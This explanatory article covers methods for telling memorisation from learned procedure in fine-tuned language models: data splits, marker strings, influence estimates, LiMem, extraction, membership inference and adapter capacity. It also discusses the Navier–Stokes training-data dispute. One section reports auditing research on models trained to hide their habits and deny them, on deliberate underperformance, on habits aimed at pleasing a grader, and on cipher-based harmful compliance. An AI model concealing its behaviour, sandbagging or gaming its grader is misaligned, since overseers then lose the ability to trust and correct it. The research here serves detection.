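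A split by date trains the model on chats from, say, January to September and tests it on chats from October to December. This most closely matches what the airline will do in practice, and it prevents the model from training on chats later than those in the test. A good score means that the model can handle the next quarter's mix of questions. But customers in October buy the same €240 ticket as customers in May, so a model that memorises answers will also do well. A drop in the score could also have either of two causes: the model may have relied on old answers, or the airline may have opened new routes with conditions it had not been given.

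Splitting by customer puts all of a person's chats in either the training set or the test set, so a passenger's repeated chats about one cancelled flight can't appear in both. If the score is much lower than with a random split, the model was probably relying on such repeats. If the scores are similar, the model can serve new customers, though the training set may still contain the answer in another customer's chat about the same issue. The split also fails when one person uses several accounts, or when a travel agency writes on behalf of hundreds of passengers under one name.

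The airline can combine these methods by training on chats up to September and testing on later chats in which both the fare and the customer are new. Few chats meet all these conditions, so the test set will be small, and its chats may be unusual.

### Marker strings

With a marker string, the airline adds something to the log that the model could know only from training on it. It might insert the sentence "My locker code is 482913" into a few chats, with the six digits chosen at random. After training, it measures the probability that the model gives to this sentence with each of the million possible codes, and ranks them. A common score for the result is exposure:

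exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

If the planted code ranks first, the exposure is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. If it ranks 500,000th, the exposure is 1 bit, about what would be expected by chance. A code would rank first by luck once in a million tries, so ranking first is very strong evidence that the model trained on the marker and stored it.

The model may remember a locker code and still calculate refunds by subtracting the fee, so this doesn't show that it memorises refunds. To test refunds, the airline can plant wrong amounts in a copy of the log and use it to train an experimental model that no customer will use. For example, a planted chat might give a refund of €468 on a €523 fare, when the rule gives €463. If the model later answers €468, it is recalling the planted chat. The airline can plant some wrong amounts once, others ten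 times and others a hundred times to find out how many repetitions it takes for a memorised answer to override the rule.

If the model doesn't reproduce a marker, the airline can confirm that the marker was in its training files and conclude that the model didn't store it well enough to reproduce. An outsider can't rule out that the company never trained on the chat, or that a filter deleted the marker first. Filters that remove duplicates, gibberish or personal details are all likely to catch a string of random digits.

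Some benchmark makers put a marker string in their files so that companies can find the files and exclude them from training. The string doesn't prevent leakage through chats, because a user who pastes in one question doesn't copy the marker with it.

### Retraining and influence

Retraining without the suspect chats gives the strongest evidence. This method applies counterfactual memorisation to a whole family of chats. To test the €240 ticket, the airline trains a new adapter without that family, using the same original model and settings. A large fall in accuracy on the ticket means the model depended on those chats.

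Training on the same chats in a different order can change the score by a few points, so the airline should train each version several times. Removing thousands of chats also leaves fewer examples from which to learn the rule. The airline should therefore train other versions with the same number of randomly chosen refund chats removed, and check whether accuracy on the €240 ticket falls further when the €240 chats are removed than when random ones are.

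If accuracy does not fall after retraining without the family of chats, the model can answer correctly without them. But the original model may still have stored those chats, or the airline may have failed to remove them all. A few remaining Spanish chats about the ticket could be enough to teach the retrained model "€180". Repeated retraining is practical for an adapter and a support log, but not for a large company's main model.

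Influence estimates aim at the same information without retraining. The formula that Ruis and colleagues used for pretraining requires an approximation of how the loss curves, and a simpler version leaves that out. One training step of size η on chat x changes the weights by −η∇L(x). To a first approximation, this changes the loss on a test question z by

change in L(z) ≈ −η ∇L(z) · ∇L(x)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, training on x lowers the loss on z. The airline adds up these changes in loss over the steps in which the model trained on x, does the same for every other chat, and ranks the chats by their totals. An adapter greatly reduces the computation, because only the entries of A and B need gradients.

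If chats with many different fares lead the ranking for a €431 question, the model has probably learned something general from them. If one chat with the same fare scores far above the rest, recall is more likely. But similar texts tend to have similar gradients, so chats about the €240 ticket may fill the top of the ranking for a €240 question even when the model subtracts. Sindlinger and colleagues similarly found that top-ranked sentences often shared only a name with the fact in question. And 5,000 near-copies may each have little influence but together determine the answer, so the airline should also add up the scores within each family of near-copies.

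A ranking only suggests which chats the answer depends on. The airline can test it by removing the 200 top-ranked chats, retraining, and comparing the result with a model retrained after removing 200 chats at random. If the two models do equally well, the ranking has not identified what the answer depends on. That result doesn't prove that the model worked the answer out, because the remaining chats may contain more copies of the answer that the ranking missed.

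### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, only OpenAI holds the records that these tests need.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and his collaborator Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems for most of a year. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) says they used Claude and Codex extensively and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster wrote that they had been putting all their drafts into Codex.

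The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Of the four official versions, a proof of A or B would show that the flow stays smooth, and a proof of C or D would show that it can break down with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. The related Euler equations are simpler and leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a flow out.

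On 7 September, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. About 12 hours later, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved versions C and D for Navier–Stokes, which resolves the prize problem. Both proofs came with a formalisation in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the timing. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, and set the model to work on all the open ones. It later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. About 10,000 agents, all copies of the model working together, produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

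#### What each side has said about the data

Buckmaster spoke with OpenAI on 6 September, before either announcement. He asked whether the model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. By his account, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

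OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, The Next Web reported. Sébastien Bubeck, who works on mathematics at OpenAI, said that the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. Neither denial settles whether OpenAI trained a model on the pair's chats. A model can learn from a chat during training and use what it learned months later, without anyone opening the chat again.

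OpenAI said on 8 September that it could not rule out that the pair's de-identified data had contributed through training. The next evening, it told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training.

These statements are compatible because the second covers much less. The first covers both men's use of all OpenAI products, while the second covers only one man's prompts in one product since about 9 July. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the project. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) raised this gap and asked how the company could now be categorical about something it had been unable to rule out. A cut-off date may be the explanation. If the newest user data in the model dated from early July, OpenAI could rule out later chats without tracing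 anyone's, but it would be no more certain about the older sessions.

#### How the proofs differ

OpenAI also points to the mathematics, describing the two sides' proofs as significantly different. Before solving Navier–Stokes, its agents found a singularity in the Euler equations with no outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof needs one. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said the model reached its Euler result by totally different means, but the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

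That second proof troubled Buckmaster. By his account, OpenAI had reached Navier–Stokes by the route he and Alpöge had quietly chosen, and had started only after the company heard about their work, though he had not seen the proof when he wrote this. The route, which depends on an outside force, was also not the obvious one. Scientific American reported in another article that many experts think of the prize problem without such a force, and that some may regard a solution that depends on one as a loophole.

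Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, not to either side. They build a solution from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is well behaved and has a smooth force, but together the layers produce a singularity. In the pair's earlier results, the combined force was no longer smooth, so they fell short of the prize problem. Both AI-assisted groups appear to have managed the missing step of keeping it smooth.

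The agents could have found the published work in their copy of the internet. They also didn't need a tip to consider an outside force, because OpenAI routinely gave some groups versions C and D of the problem. According to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a compilation of posts about the affair, the mathematician Terence Tao read Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers and saw no obstacle in principle to extending the method to Navier–Stokes. So a shared method is only weak evidence that the model learned from the drafts. The differences are weak evidence that it didn't, since a model could learn one useful step from a draft and use it to prove something else.

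#### Which records could settle it

OpenAI's own records would be more informative than the proofs. A check could start with the type of account the two men used and its settings in each month of the project. If the account type and settings excluded their conversations from training throughout, and neither man had clicked a rating that overrode this, the remaining question would be whether OpenAI's systems had applied the settings correctly.

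An auditor would also need a complete, dated list of the model's training data. If OpenAI built the model on an earlier one, or used another model to write some of its training material, the list has to include those models' training data too. OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version of the model during the search, so the auditor would need to know what data had been added.

With access to that data, the auditor could apply the searches described above, using drafts supplied by Buckmaster and Alpöge. A program would look for long runs of words and formulas from the drafts. A match with a passage they had never published would be strong evidence that the training data contained the passage or something derived from it. An embedding search could find reworded passages, but it would also return papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, because the drafts build on those papers. The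 auditor would have to look for the steps that appear in the drafts and in no public paper.

An accidental marker string would be especially useful. Drafts often contain candidates, such as invented notation, a constant that is larger than it needs to be, or a mistake corrected in a later version. Anyone can look for these in OpenAI's published proof without access to the training data. Several matches would be hard to explain by a shared method, but a lack of matches would prove little because a model can use an idea and write it up in its own notation.

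Information could also have travelled by other routes, which other records would help to check. Access logs would test Chen's statement that nobody searched user data. The 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged while producing the Navier–Stokes proof could show where the smooth force first came up and whether an agent had just read a relevant paper. If the idea appeared without a visible source, though, the messages would not show whether the model had worked it out or remembered it.

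Finding the drafts in the training data would not prove that they made a difference. To establish that, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and repeat the search. Bubeck put the cost of the computation at several million dollars, and Willison calculated that the output of all the agents would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. One search could succeed or fail by luck, so a fair comparison needs several with each model. Ten searches with each, at $5 million apiece, would cost $100 million, not counting retraining. A cheaper check would compare how probable the crucial steps are under versions of the model trained with and without the drafts. This would show whether the drafts changed those probabilities, but not whether the agents would have failed without them.

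De-identification does not change this analysis much. It protects people from exposure by removing or replacing details that identify them, such as names, email addresses and account numbers, but it was never meant to protect what they know. If a program strips Buckmaster's name from a draft, a model can learn the draft's argument for keeping the force smooth just as well. Similarly, the airline could delete every passenger's name from its log and still reveal its refund policy to whoever trains on it.

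Deleting the link between a conversation and an account can make an idea harder to trace, because the company can no longer call up everything that one customer contributed and has to search by content instead. It might then be unable to rule out that a particular person's chats had helped. The Week's *Proof* (2026), a press round-up from 13 October, quotes the columnist Zeynep Tufekci asking whether OpenAI would "even be able to tell". If OpenAI kept good records, it could probably tell whether the drafts were in the training data, but whether they had helped is much harder to establish. The round-up also reports Buckmaster and Alpöge as saying that the proof "ripped off" their work, a stronger charge than Buckmaster made in his statement. No independent audit or settlement appears to have become public since.

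Researchers who use these tools for unpublished work can make a later check easier by keeping dated copies of what they paste in and recording their privacy settings. They can also give a lemma an odd but harmless name or use an unusual constant. A filter for personal details is less likely to remove these than a string of random digits.

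## Tests that need only the model

A regulator, or a bank thinking of buying the airline's assistant, would not have the chat log but could still prompt the model and compare its answers. With a copy of the model's weights, they could also inspect the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

### Changing the question

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, turned perturbation tests, which make a recalled answer wrong while the method still works, into a score called LiMem:

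LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

LiMem is the share of all the questions that the model solves in their original form but fails after a small change. It equals Acc × (1 − CR), where Acc is the share of the original questions that the model solves, and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those solved questions that it still solves after the change. Suppose two models each solve 900 of 1,000 questions, so both have an Acc of 0.9. If the first still solves 360 of its 900 after the change, its CR is 0.4 and its LiMem is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the second still solves 855, its CR is 0.95 and its LiMem is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

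A low score is evidence against memorisation only if accuracy is high. A model that solves 40 of the 1,000 questions can't score above 0.04, even if it memorised all 40.

The questions in the study were puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example. Zoey says, "Oliver is not a knight." Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would then be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

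If Zoey's statement becomes "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight" and Oliver's stays as it was, the same kind of reasoning shows that both are knaves, so a model that recalls the old answer gets Oliver wrong. *Logic-RL*'s second change puts Oliver's statement before Zoey's. This tests how much the model depends on the wording, but a model that has memorised the answer can still pass because reordering doesn't change it.

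Xie, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on such puzzles, usually 1,000 at a time. On training puzzles with eight people, LiMem reached about 0.5 under several kinds of change. Changing a puzzle's logic reduced accuracy more than changing its language. But the models also got better at unseen puzzles, including ones with more or fewer people than the training puzzles. Training GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no working raised its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles from almost zero to 52%. A model with a high LiMem may therefore still have learned a procedure. The study used synthetic puzzles and no user logs.

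LiMem can even rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose accuracy on the training puzzles is 0.30 early on and CR is 0.2, for a LiMem of 0.24. Later, accuracy is 0.95 and CR is 0.5, for a LiMem of 0.475. The score has nearly doubled, though the model now still solves half of its solved puzzles after they are changed, up from a fifth. Llama3-8B showed a similar pattern during training, as its LiMem rose while it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after a change. Reports of LiMem should therefore include Acc and CR.

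### When the new question is harder

The altered question may be harder than the original, so a model could do worse on it even if it has memorised nothing. In the airline's case, 243 − 75 requires borrowing twice and 240 − 60 only once, so a model that subtracts imperfectly would do worse on the first.

Xie, Huang and colleagues limited this problem when they built the puzzles. Their program replaced one statement, or part of one, with a newly generated one and kept the number of people the same. It then solved the new puzzle to make sure that the answer had changed. They also made the same changes to test puzzles, which the model had not trained on. If the changes made the puzzles harder, the model should also fail the altered versions of many test puzzles it had solved. In general, among the puzzles they had originally solved, the fine-tuned models failed the altered version more often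 for training puzzles than for test puzzles, and difficulty alone doesn't explain that difference.

The comparison with unseen puzzles also accounts for occasional mistakes. A model that has memorised nothing but gets one question in ten wrong would have a CR of 0.9 and a LiMem of 0.09. If the test counted a puzzle as solved only when the model answered correctly after each of five separate changes, and the mistakes were independent, CR would drop to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and LiMem would rise to 0.37.

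An outsider can't reliably tell which questions were in the fine-tuning data. The bank might guess that the log contains many chats about the €240 ticket, but if the guess is wrong, consistent answers aren't evidence either way about memorisation. If the model from before fine-tuning is available, the bank can use it as a baseline on both versions of each question.

Some changes test something other than memory. When the researchers told the models that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell to nearly zero. They suggest that the models were biased towards treating knights as truthful. A model could reason well about the puzzles and still fail to follow such an instruction. It's better to change one thing at a time. If the airline's assistant handles new fares correctly but doesn't apply the new €75 fee, it has probably learned to subtract €60. If it fails on new fares as well,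 it is more likely to have memorised amounts.

*Logic-RL* used LiMem to compare two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model: supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on new puzzles slightly, while LiMem rose quickly. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy much more, and LiMem barely changed or fell. However, the supervised training set included only the shortest correct solution to each puzzle, so the comparison may understate how well supervised training works in general.

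### Getting the text back

Extraction means prompting a model until it reproduces training text word for word. A passenger who kept a copy of her chat could type in the first half of a long message and see whether the assistant completes it. The match has to be long enough to rule out luck. The assistant could produce "I'm sorry for the inconvenience" by chance, but forty matching words about her missing violin and her daughter's wedding almost certainly came from her chat. Someone without a copy of any chat can still collect passages that look memorised, but can't easily confirm their source.

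*LogitTrace* measured how much training text can be extracted from low-rank adapters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a set of mathematics problems for 32 passes, then gave it part of each problem and counted exact completions. The original model already completed 17.8%. Fine-tuned models completed 27.2% with an adapter of rank 8, 58.9% at rank 64 and 78.5% at rank 512, so the rank-8 adapter added only about nine points. Zhao and colleagues made just three passes over WildChat, and most passages in a user log would appear less often and in messier form than these problems did.

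Counting exact matches can miss much of the training data that a model reproduces. In *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models*, Barbero and colleagues (2025) prompted models with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. The models wrote out examples resembling the data that developers had used after pretraining to improve instruction following and reasoning. The researchers compared texts by their embeddings, and estimated that approximate string matching would have undercounted the recovered data by at least a factor of ten. A base model trained on the recovered examples regained a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

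A close paraphrase of a training conversation is weaker evidence of memorisation than an exact copy, because a model that has learned how refund chats usually go could write a similar one without recalling any of them. The paraphrase is still almost as useful as the original to someone who wants to copy the training set.

### Guessing from the probabilities

Membership inference is a guess, from the probabilities a model gives to a text, about whether the model trained on it. The simplest version flags any text with unusually low perplexity, meaning that the model finds each next token easy to predict. But a model also finds clichés easy to predict. A better version subtracts the original model's score:

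score(x) = (1/T) Σₜ [log p_tuned(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log p_original(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

T is the number of tokens in the text x. If the fine-tuned model comes as a separate adapter file, anyone with the weights can compute the second term by switching the adapter off.

Suppose the reply to the passenger who got €290 back on a €317 fare has an average log-probability of −2.1 before fine-tuning and −0.6 after it, for a score of 1.5. The bank then invents a version with €285, which scores 1.4. Nearly all the rise therefore came from learning how the airline's staff write, so the score of 1.5 is not strong evidence that the model memorised the answer.

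*LogitTrace* includes a plain perplexity test among its comparisons. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the test flagged 87.6% of the problems that the researchers treated as contaminated and 1.1% of those they treated as clean. On the newer Qwen-3-8B, it flagged 70.0% of the contaminated problems and 39.7% of the clean ones. Rephrasing the contaminated problems cut the detection rate on Qwen-2.5-7B to 29.2%. These rates concern suspected exposure in earlier training, not fine-tuning. They also make the test look better than it is, because the researchers counted a problem as contaminated only if the model could complete its text exactly, and text that a model can recite usually has low perplexity.

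Even at the best of these error rates, most of the messages a test flags can be false positives if few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose the bank tests 10,000 messages, of which 100 were in the log. At the rates for Qwen-2.5-7B, the test would correctly flag about 88 of the 100 but wrongly flag about 109 of the other 9,900. At the rates for Qwen-3-8B, it would correctly flag 70 and wrongly flag about 3,930.

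### Books that surfaced after fine-tuning

Text that a model recites after fine-tuning may already have been in its weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) split novels into passages of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise the plot of each one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to reproduce each passage from its summary, then gave the models summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

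Before this training, GPT-4o followed the plots in its own words. On average, 7% of a test book's words fell within matching runs of five or more words, and no run was longer than 26 words. After training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced long passages by more than 30 other authors. For some books, the matching runs covered 85% to 90% of the text, and the longest was more than 460 words.

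The coverage figures need careful interpretation. The researchers sampled 100 replies to each summary and counted every word of the book that fell within a run of at least five words matching any reply. They removed phrases that were already in the summary, and tests against unrelated books gave much lower scores. But in the tests on authors outside the training set, about three-quarters of the covered words lay only in runs of five to nine words. Long runs are more convincing evidence, and for *Coraline*, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of the book.

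To find out what made the models reproduce the text, Liu and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data and tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, worked about as well as training on Murakami. Training on simple machine-written stories produced almost no long matches. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on text like that seen in pretraining restores a model's access to what it stored then. That's plausible, but the machine-written stories also differ from Woolf in style, and the comparison used only one test book.

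The main conclusion doesn't depend on that explanation, because the models could not have learned *The Handmaid's Tale* from Murakami or Woolf. A test on Llama-3.1-405B, whose developer released versions from before and after chat training, also supports this conclusion. The base model reproduced up to 92% of a book by the same measure. Chat training reduced the scores to 10–25%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised them again to 50–80%.

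This complicates extraction tests on a conversation log. If the airline's assistant starts reciting its conditions of carriage after fine-tuning, the text may have come from the log, or from the airline's website through pretraining. The original model's failure to recite the text would not rule out pretraining, since GPT-4o mostly failed to recite books it had evidently stored. A stronger control is to fine-tune the original model on another company's support chats and see whether the airline's conditions still appear. The results with synthetic stories suggest that the wrong kind of control set may bring out no stored text.

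The book study also showed that a model often reproduces a different passage from the one requested. Among GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 40% came from elsewhere in the same book, so an extraction test should compare each reply with the whole suspected source.

### Watching an answer form

The remaining tests examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at each of its layers. *LogitTrace* takes the activations from each layer just before the model answers a mathematics problem and passes them through the model's output matrix. This gives a provisional probability for each digit from 0 to 9 at every layer. A small neural network then classifies the sequence of probabilities across layers as contaminated or clean. On contaminated problems, the models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers.

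Across four models, the method flagged 88% to 96% of contaminated problems in their original wording, and 6% to 15% of clean ones. It flagged 56% to 93% of contaminated problems after they were rephrased, far more than a search for exact completions did. French translations were harder to detect, and on Qwen-2.5-7B it flagged only 20% of them.

The contaminated and clean problems came from different collections, so the classifier may have learned partly to tell the collections apart. The adapter experiment avoids this weakness by using the same problems before and after fine-tuning. The classifier flagged 2.2% of them before fine-tuning, 14.9% with the rank-8 adapter and 45.1% at rank 512. The signal therefore responds to training, but even at rank 512 the test missed more than half of the problems, which the model had trained on 32 times. Extraction did better on these problems, but it tests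 memory for the question's text, while *LogitTrace* examines how the answer forms.

The method flagged 94.9% of the mathematics questions in MMLU as familiar to one model, and that model scored 33 points higher on them than on the rest. The researchers read this as a sign of contamination, but easy questions could produce the same pattern, because a model might settle on their answers early too. The method also needs access to the model's layers and so far works only for numerical answers, so it would suit refund amounts but not complaints about lost luggage.

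### A direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a general difference between reasoning and recall. They took a model's activations at the last token of each question, just before it answers, and calculated

r = (mean activation on reasoning questions) − (mean activation on memory questions)

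A question such as "What is (5 + 2) × 3?" belongs in the first group, and a question about a capital city belongs in the second. The resulting list of numbers, r, is a direction in activation space. The further a question's activations lie along r, the more the model processes it like a typical reasoning question.

GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in a large exam required. The questions' positions along r had rank correlations with these ratings of 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Pushing the activations along r raised Gemma2-9B's score on the exam's reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, but most other gains across four models and six tests were under 8 points, and a few were zero.

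The correlation is with the kind of question, but the bank wants to know whether the assistant worked out its answer or recalled it. A refund question calls for subtraction even if the assistant answers it from memory. Hong and colleagues report one result that bears more closely on recall. They pushed activations slightly away from reasoning and compared scores on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, with scores on versions with new numbers. Performance suffered more on the new versions, and a small push even helped a little on GSM8K itself. That would make sense if the models had seen the public problems in training. But the main results include no figure for how often the direction correctly labels a single answer as recalled. The models were also small, the answers were short, and the training data did not come from user logs.

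Xie, Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama3-8B's internal activations to predict which of its solved puzzles the model would still solve after a change. On three-person puzzles the classifier's AUC was 0.70, meaning that it ranked a puzzle the model would still solve above one it wouldn't 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A classifier that used only text, such as the puzzle's wording, had an AUC of 0.63. With predictions this weak, the bank would do better to change the question and check whether the model still answers it correctly.

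### Comparing the model before and after

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can leave detectable traces in a model's activations even when it reads unrelated text. They ran 10,000 random texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in its activations over the first few tokens. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, converting this difference into words gave terms such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations while it wrote made it mention cakes in unrelated replies.

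The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had trained on. After asking the models five questions, the agent identified the broad subject or aim for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. For finer details, the success rates were 30% for the first agent and 1% for the chat-only agent.

All 33 models were trained on narrow, artificial datasets, and the mark seems to depend on that narrowness. Adding one unrelated text for every ten in the training set weakened it considerably. When the training set was half unrelated text, the agent's average grade fell below the level needed to name the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no mark. The method might therefore work on an assistant fine-tuned only on refund chats, but probably not on a model trained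 on something as varied as WildChat.

The activation difference would reveal only that the training was about refunds. When the researchers removed this difference from the models' activations, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting unrelated text. They interpret the difference as overfitting to whatever the training examples had in common. A model could show a constant bias towards talk of fares and cancellations whether it had learned to calculate refunds by subtraction or had memorised a list of amounts.

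### Training a model to describe itself

An introspection adapter is a low-rank adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe, in plain language, what its fine-tuning taught it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model to have known habits, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter across many of these copies to make each copy name its own habit when questioned. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. They then attached the adapter to models with habits that were not in the adapter's training.

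The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained not to admit to them. An AI investigator had ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any of them was right. It identified the habit 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Another model had 52 known habits, and the aim behind them was to score well with the system that graded its replies. The adapter revealed 16 of these habits but never the aim.

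The method's main weakness is false reports. Shenoy and colleagues write that the adapter tends to falsely report habits from its training set in models that have none of them, especially the original model. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of replies from two models that did this and in 16% of replies from models that did not. The method also takes a lot of work to set up, because someone has to build the fine-tuned copies first, but the finished adapter takes little effort to use on further models derived from the same original.

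Nobody appears to have used an introspection adapter to detect memorised answers. The study covered general habits, whereas "I say €180 without subtracting" describes how a model produces one particular answer. The adapter may also miss details that appear only in users' messages. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, and the adapter often revealed that they had stopped refusing but did not reveal the cipher. The researchers point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models were not trained to produce. In a support log, much of the important information is also in the customer's messages.

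For the bank, the easiest useful test is to change the fares and the fee and check whether the refunds change accordingly. The other tests mostly help explain a failure or trace a passage of text.

| Test | Access needed | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation (LiMem) | Replies to questions of the tester's choice | Answers that don't survive a small change to the question | Stored answers in a model that can also work them out; whether fine-tuning taught the method |
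| Extraction | Replies, and a copy of the suspected text | Text the model can recite | Text it stored but doesn't recite; whether the text came from pretraining or fine-tuning |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities, ideally from the original model too | Texts that are suspiciously easy for the model to predict | Many rephrased texts; whether the model uses the text to answer |
| *LogitTrace* | Activations at every layer, and labelled examples to train the classifier | Numerical answers that form unusually early | Over half of the problems in the adapter test; answers in words |
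| Reasoning–recall direction | Activations | Whether the model treats a question as one for reasoning or for recall | Whether it recalled a particular answer |
| Activation differences | Weights from before and after fine-tuning | The subject of narrow fine-tuning | Broad or mixed training data; whether the model learned a method or answers |
| Introspection adapter | Weights, and many fine-tuned copies of the same original model | General habits learned in fine-tuning | Many habits and their underlying aim; untested on memorised answers |

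## How much an adapter can store

A common argument holds that a low-rank adapter is too small to memorise answers, so a model that improves with one must have learned something general. It rests on four premises:

1. An adapter can store only a limited amount of information.
2. The conversation log contains more than that.
3. An adapter without room for the log has no room for the answers to the test questions either.
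4. An adapter that has not stored the answers can raise the test score only through a general procedure.

An adapter can store only so much, and a large enough log exceeds that limit. But the answers to a test take up a tiny fraction of the space a large log needs, so an adapter too small to store the log can still store the answers. An adapter that stores no answers can still raise a score by changing the format of the replies or by bringing out an ability the model already had.

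### Counting stored bits

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a random two-digit code carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. If a model gives a text x the probability p(x), a standard coding method can encode x in about −log₂ p(x) bits. The more of x the model has stored, the fewer bits x takes.

Compression alone doesn't separate storage from skill, since a model that has learned English can compress an English sentence it has never seen. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random tokens, which contain nothing general to learn. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the method to adapters. They count

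stored bits = max(0, −log₂ Q(x) + log₂ p(x))

where Q(x) is the probability that the random process would produce x. Each of their sequences had 64 tokens drawn from a set of 2,048, and so carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model gives every token in a sequence a probability of 1/2, the sequence takes only 64 bits to encode, and the adapter has stored the other 640. On random sequences from outside the training set, the small-model adapters scored almost zero, as they should.

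Morris and colleagues estimate that whole models trained from scratch store about 3.6 bits per parameter. On a tiny model with 2.2 million parameters, Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 bits per parameter with full fine-tuning, 3.40 with a rank-16 adapter and 2.39 with a rank-1 adapter. An adapter on the MLP layers, which process each place in the text separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter, compared with 2.03 for one of about the same size on the attention layers, which combine information from different places. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest model in the study, a rank-1 adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter, and the figure was still rising when training stopped.

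Thinking Machines uses an estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which comes from earlier work on whole models and synthetic facts. Based on the adapter measurements, this estimate is reasonable and perhaps slightly low, but applying it to a model with 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

### A log and a benchmark

An adapter of rank r on a d × k matrix trains r(d + k) numbers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with seven such matrices each, and in every layer the seven values of d + k add up to 81,920. At rank 16, the adapter therefore trains

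16 × 81,920 × 32 ≈ 41.9 million numbers

The rank-16 adapter has 41.9 million parameters. At 2 bits each, they can hold about 84 million bits, or 10 megabytes. Thinking Machines counts 0.70 billion parameters at rank 256, which scales down to about 44 million at rank 16. Including an adapter on the model's output matrix would explain the difference.

The total loss during the first pass over a dataset gives an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise it. Thinking Machines puts this at around 1 bit per token for typical language-model data. A log of a million conversations with 400 reply tokens each would then need up to 400 million bits, nearly five times what the adapter can hold. Ten thousand test answers need a million bits even at a generous 100 bits each (a choice among four options carries only 2 bits), and the adapter can hold 84 times that amount.

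The table repeats the calculation with other measured rates.

| Bits per parameter | Where the rate was measured | Room in the rank-16 adapter | Share of the log that fits | Benchmarks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | Rank-1 adapter on Pythia-70M, a small open model | 31 million bits | 8% | 31 |
| 2.0 | Rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84 million bits | 21% | 84 |
| 3.4 | Rank-16 adapter on the 2.2-million-parameter model | 143 million bits | 36% | 143 |
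| 3.6 | Whole models trained from scratch | 151 million bits | 38% | 151 |

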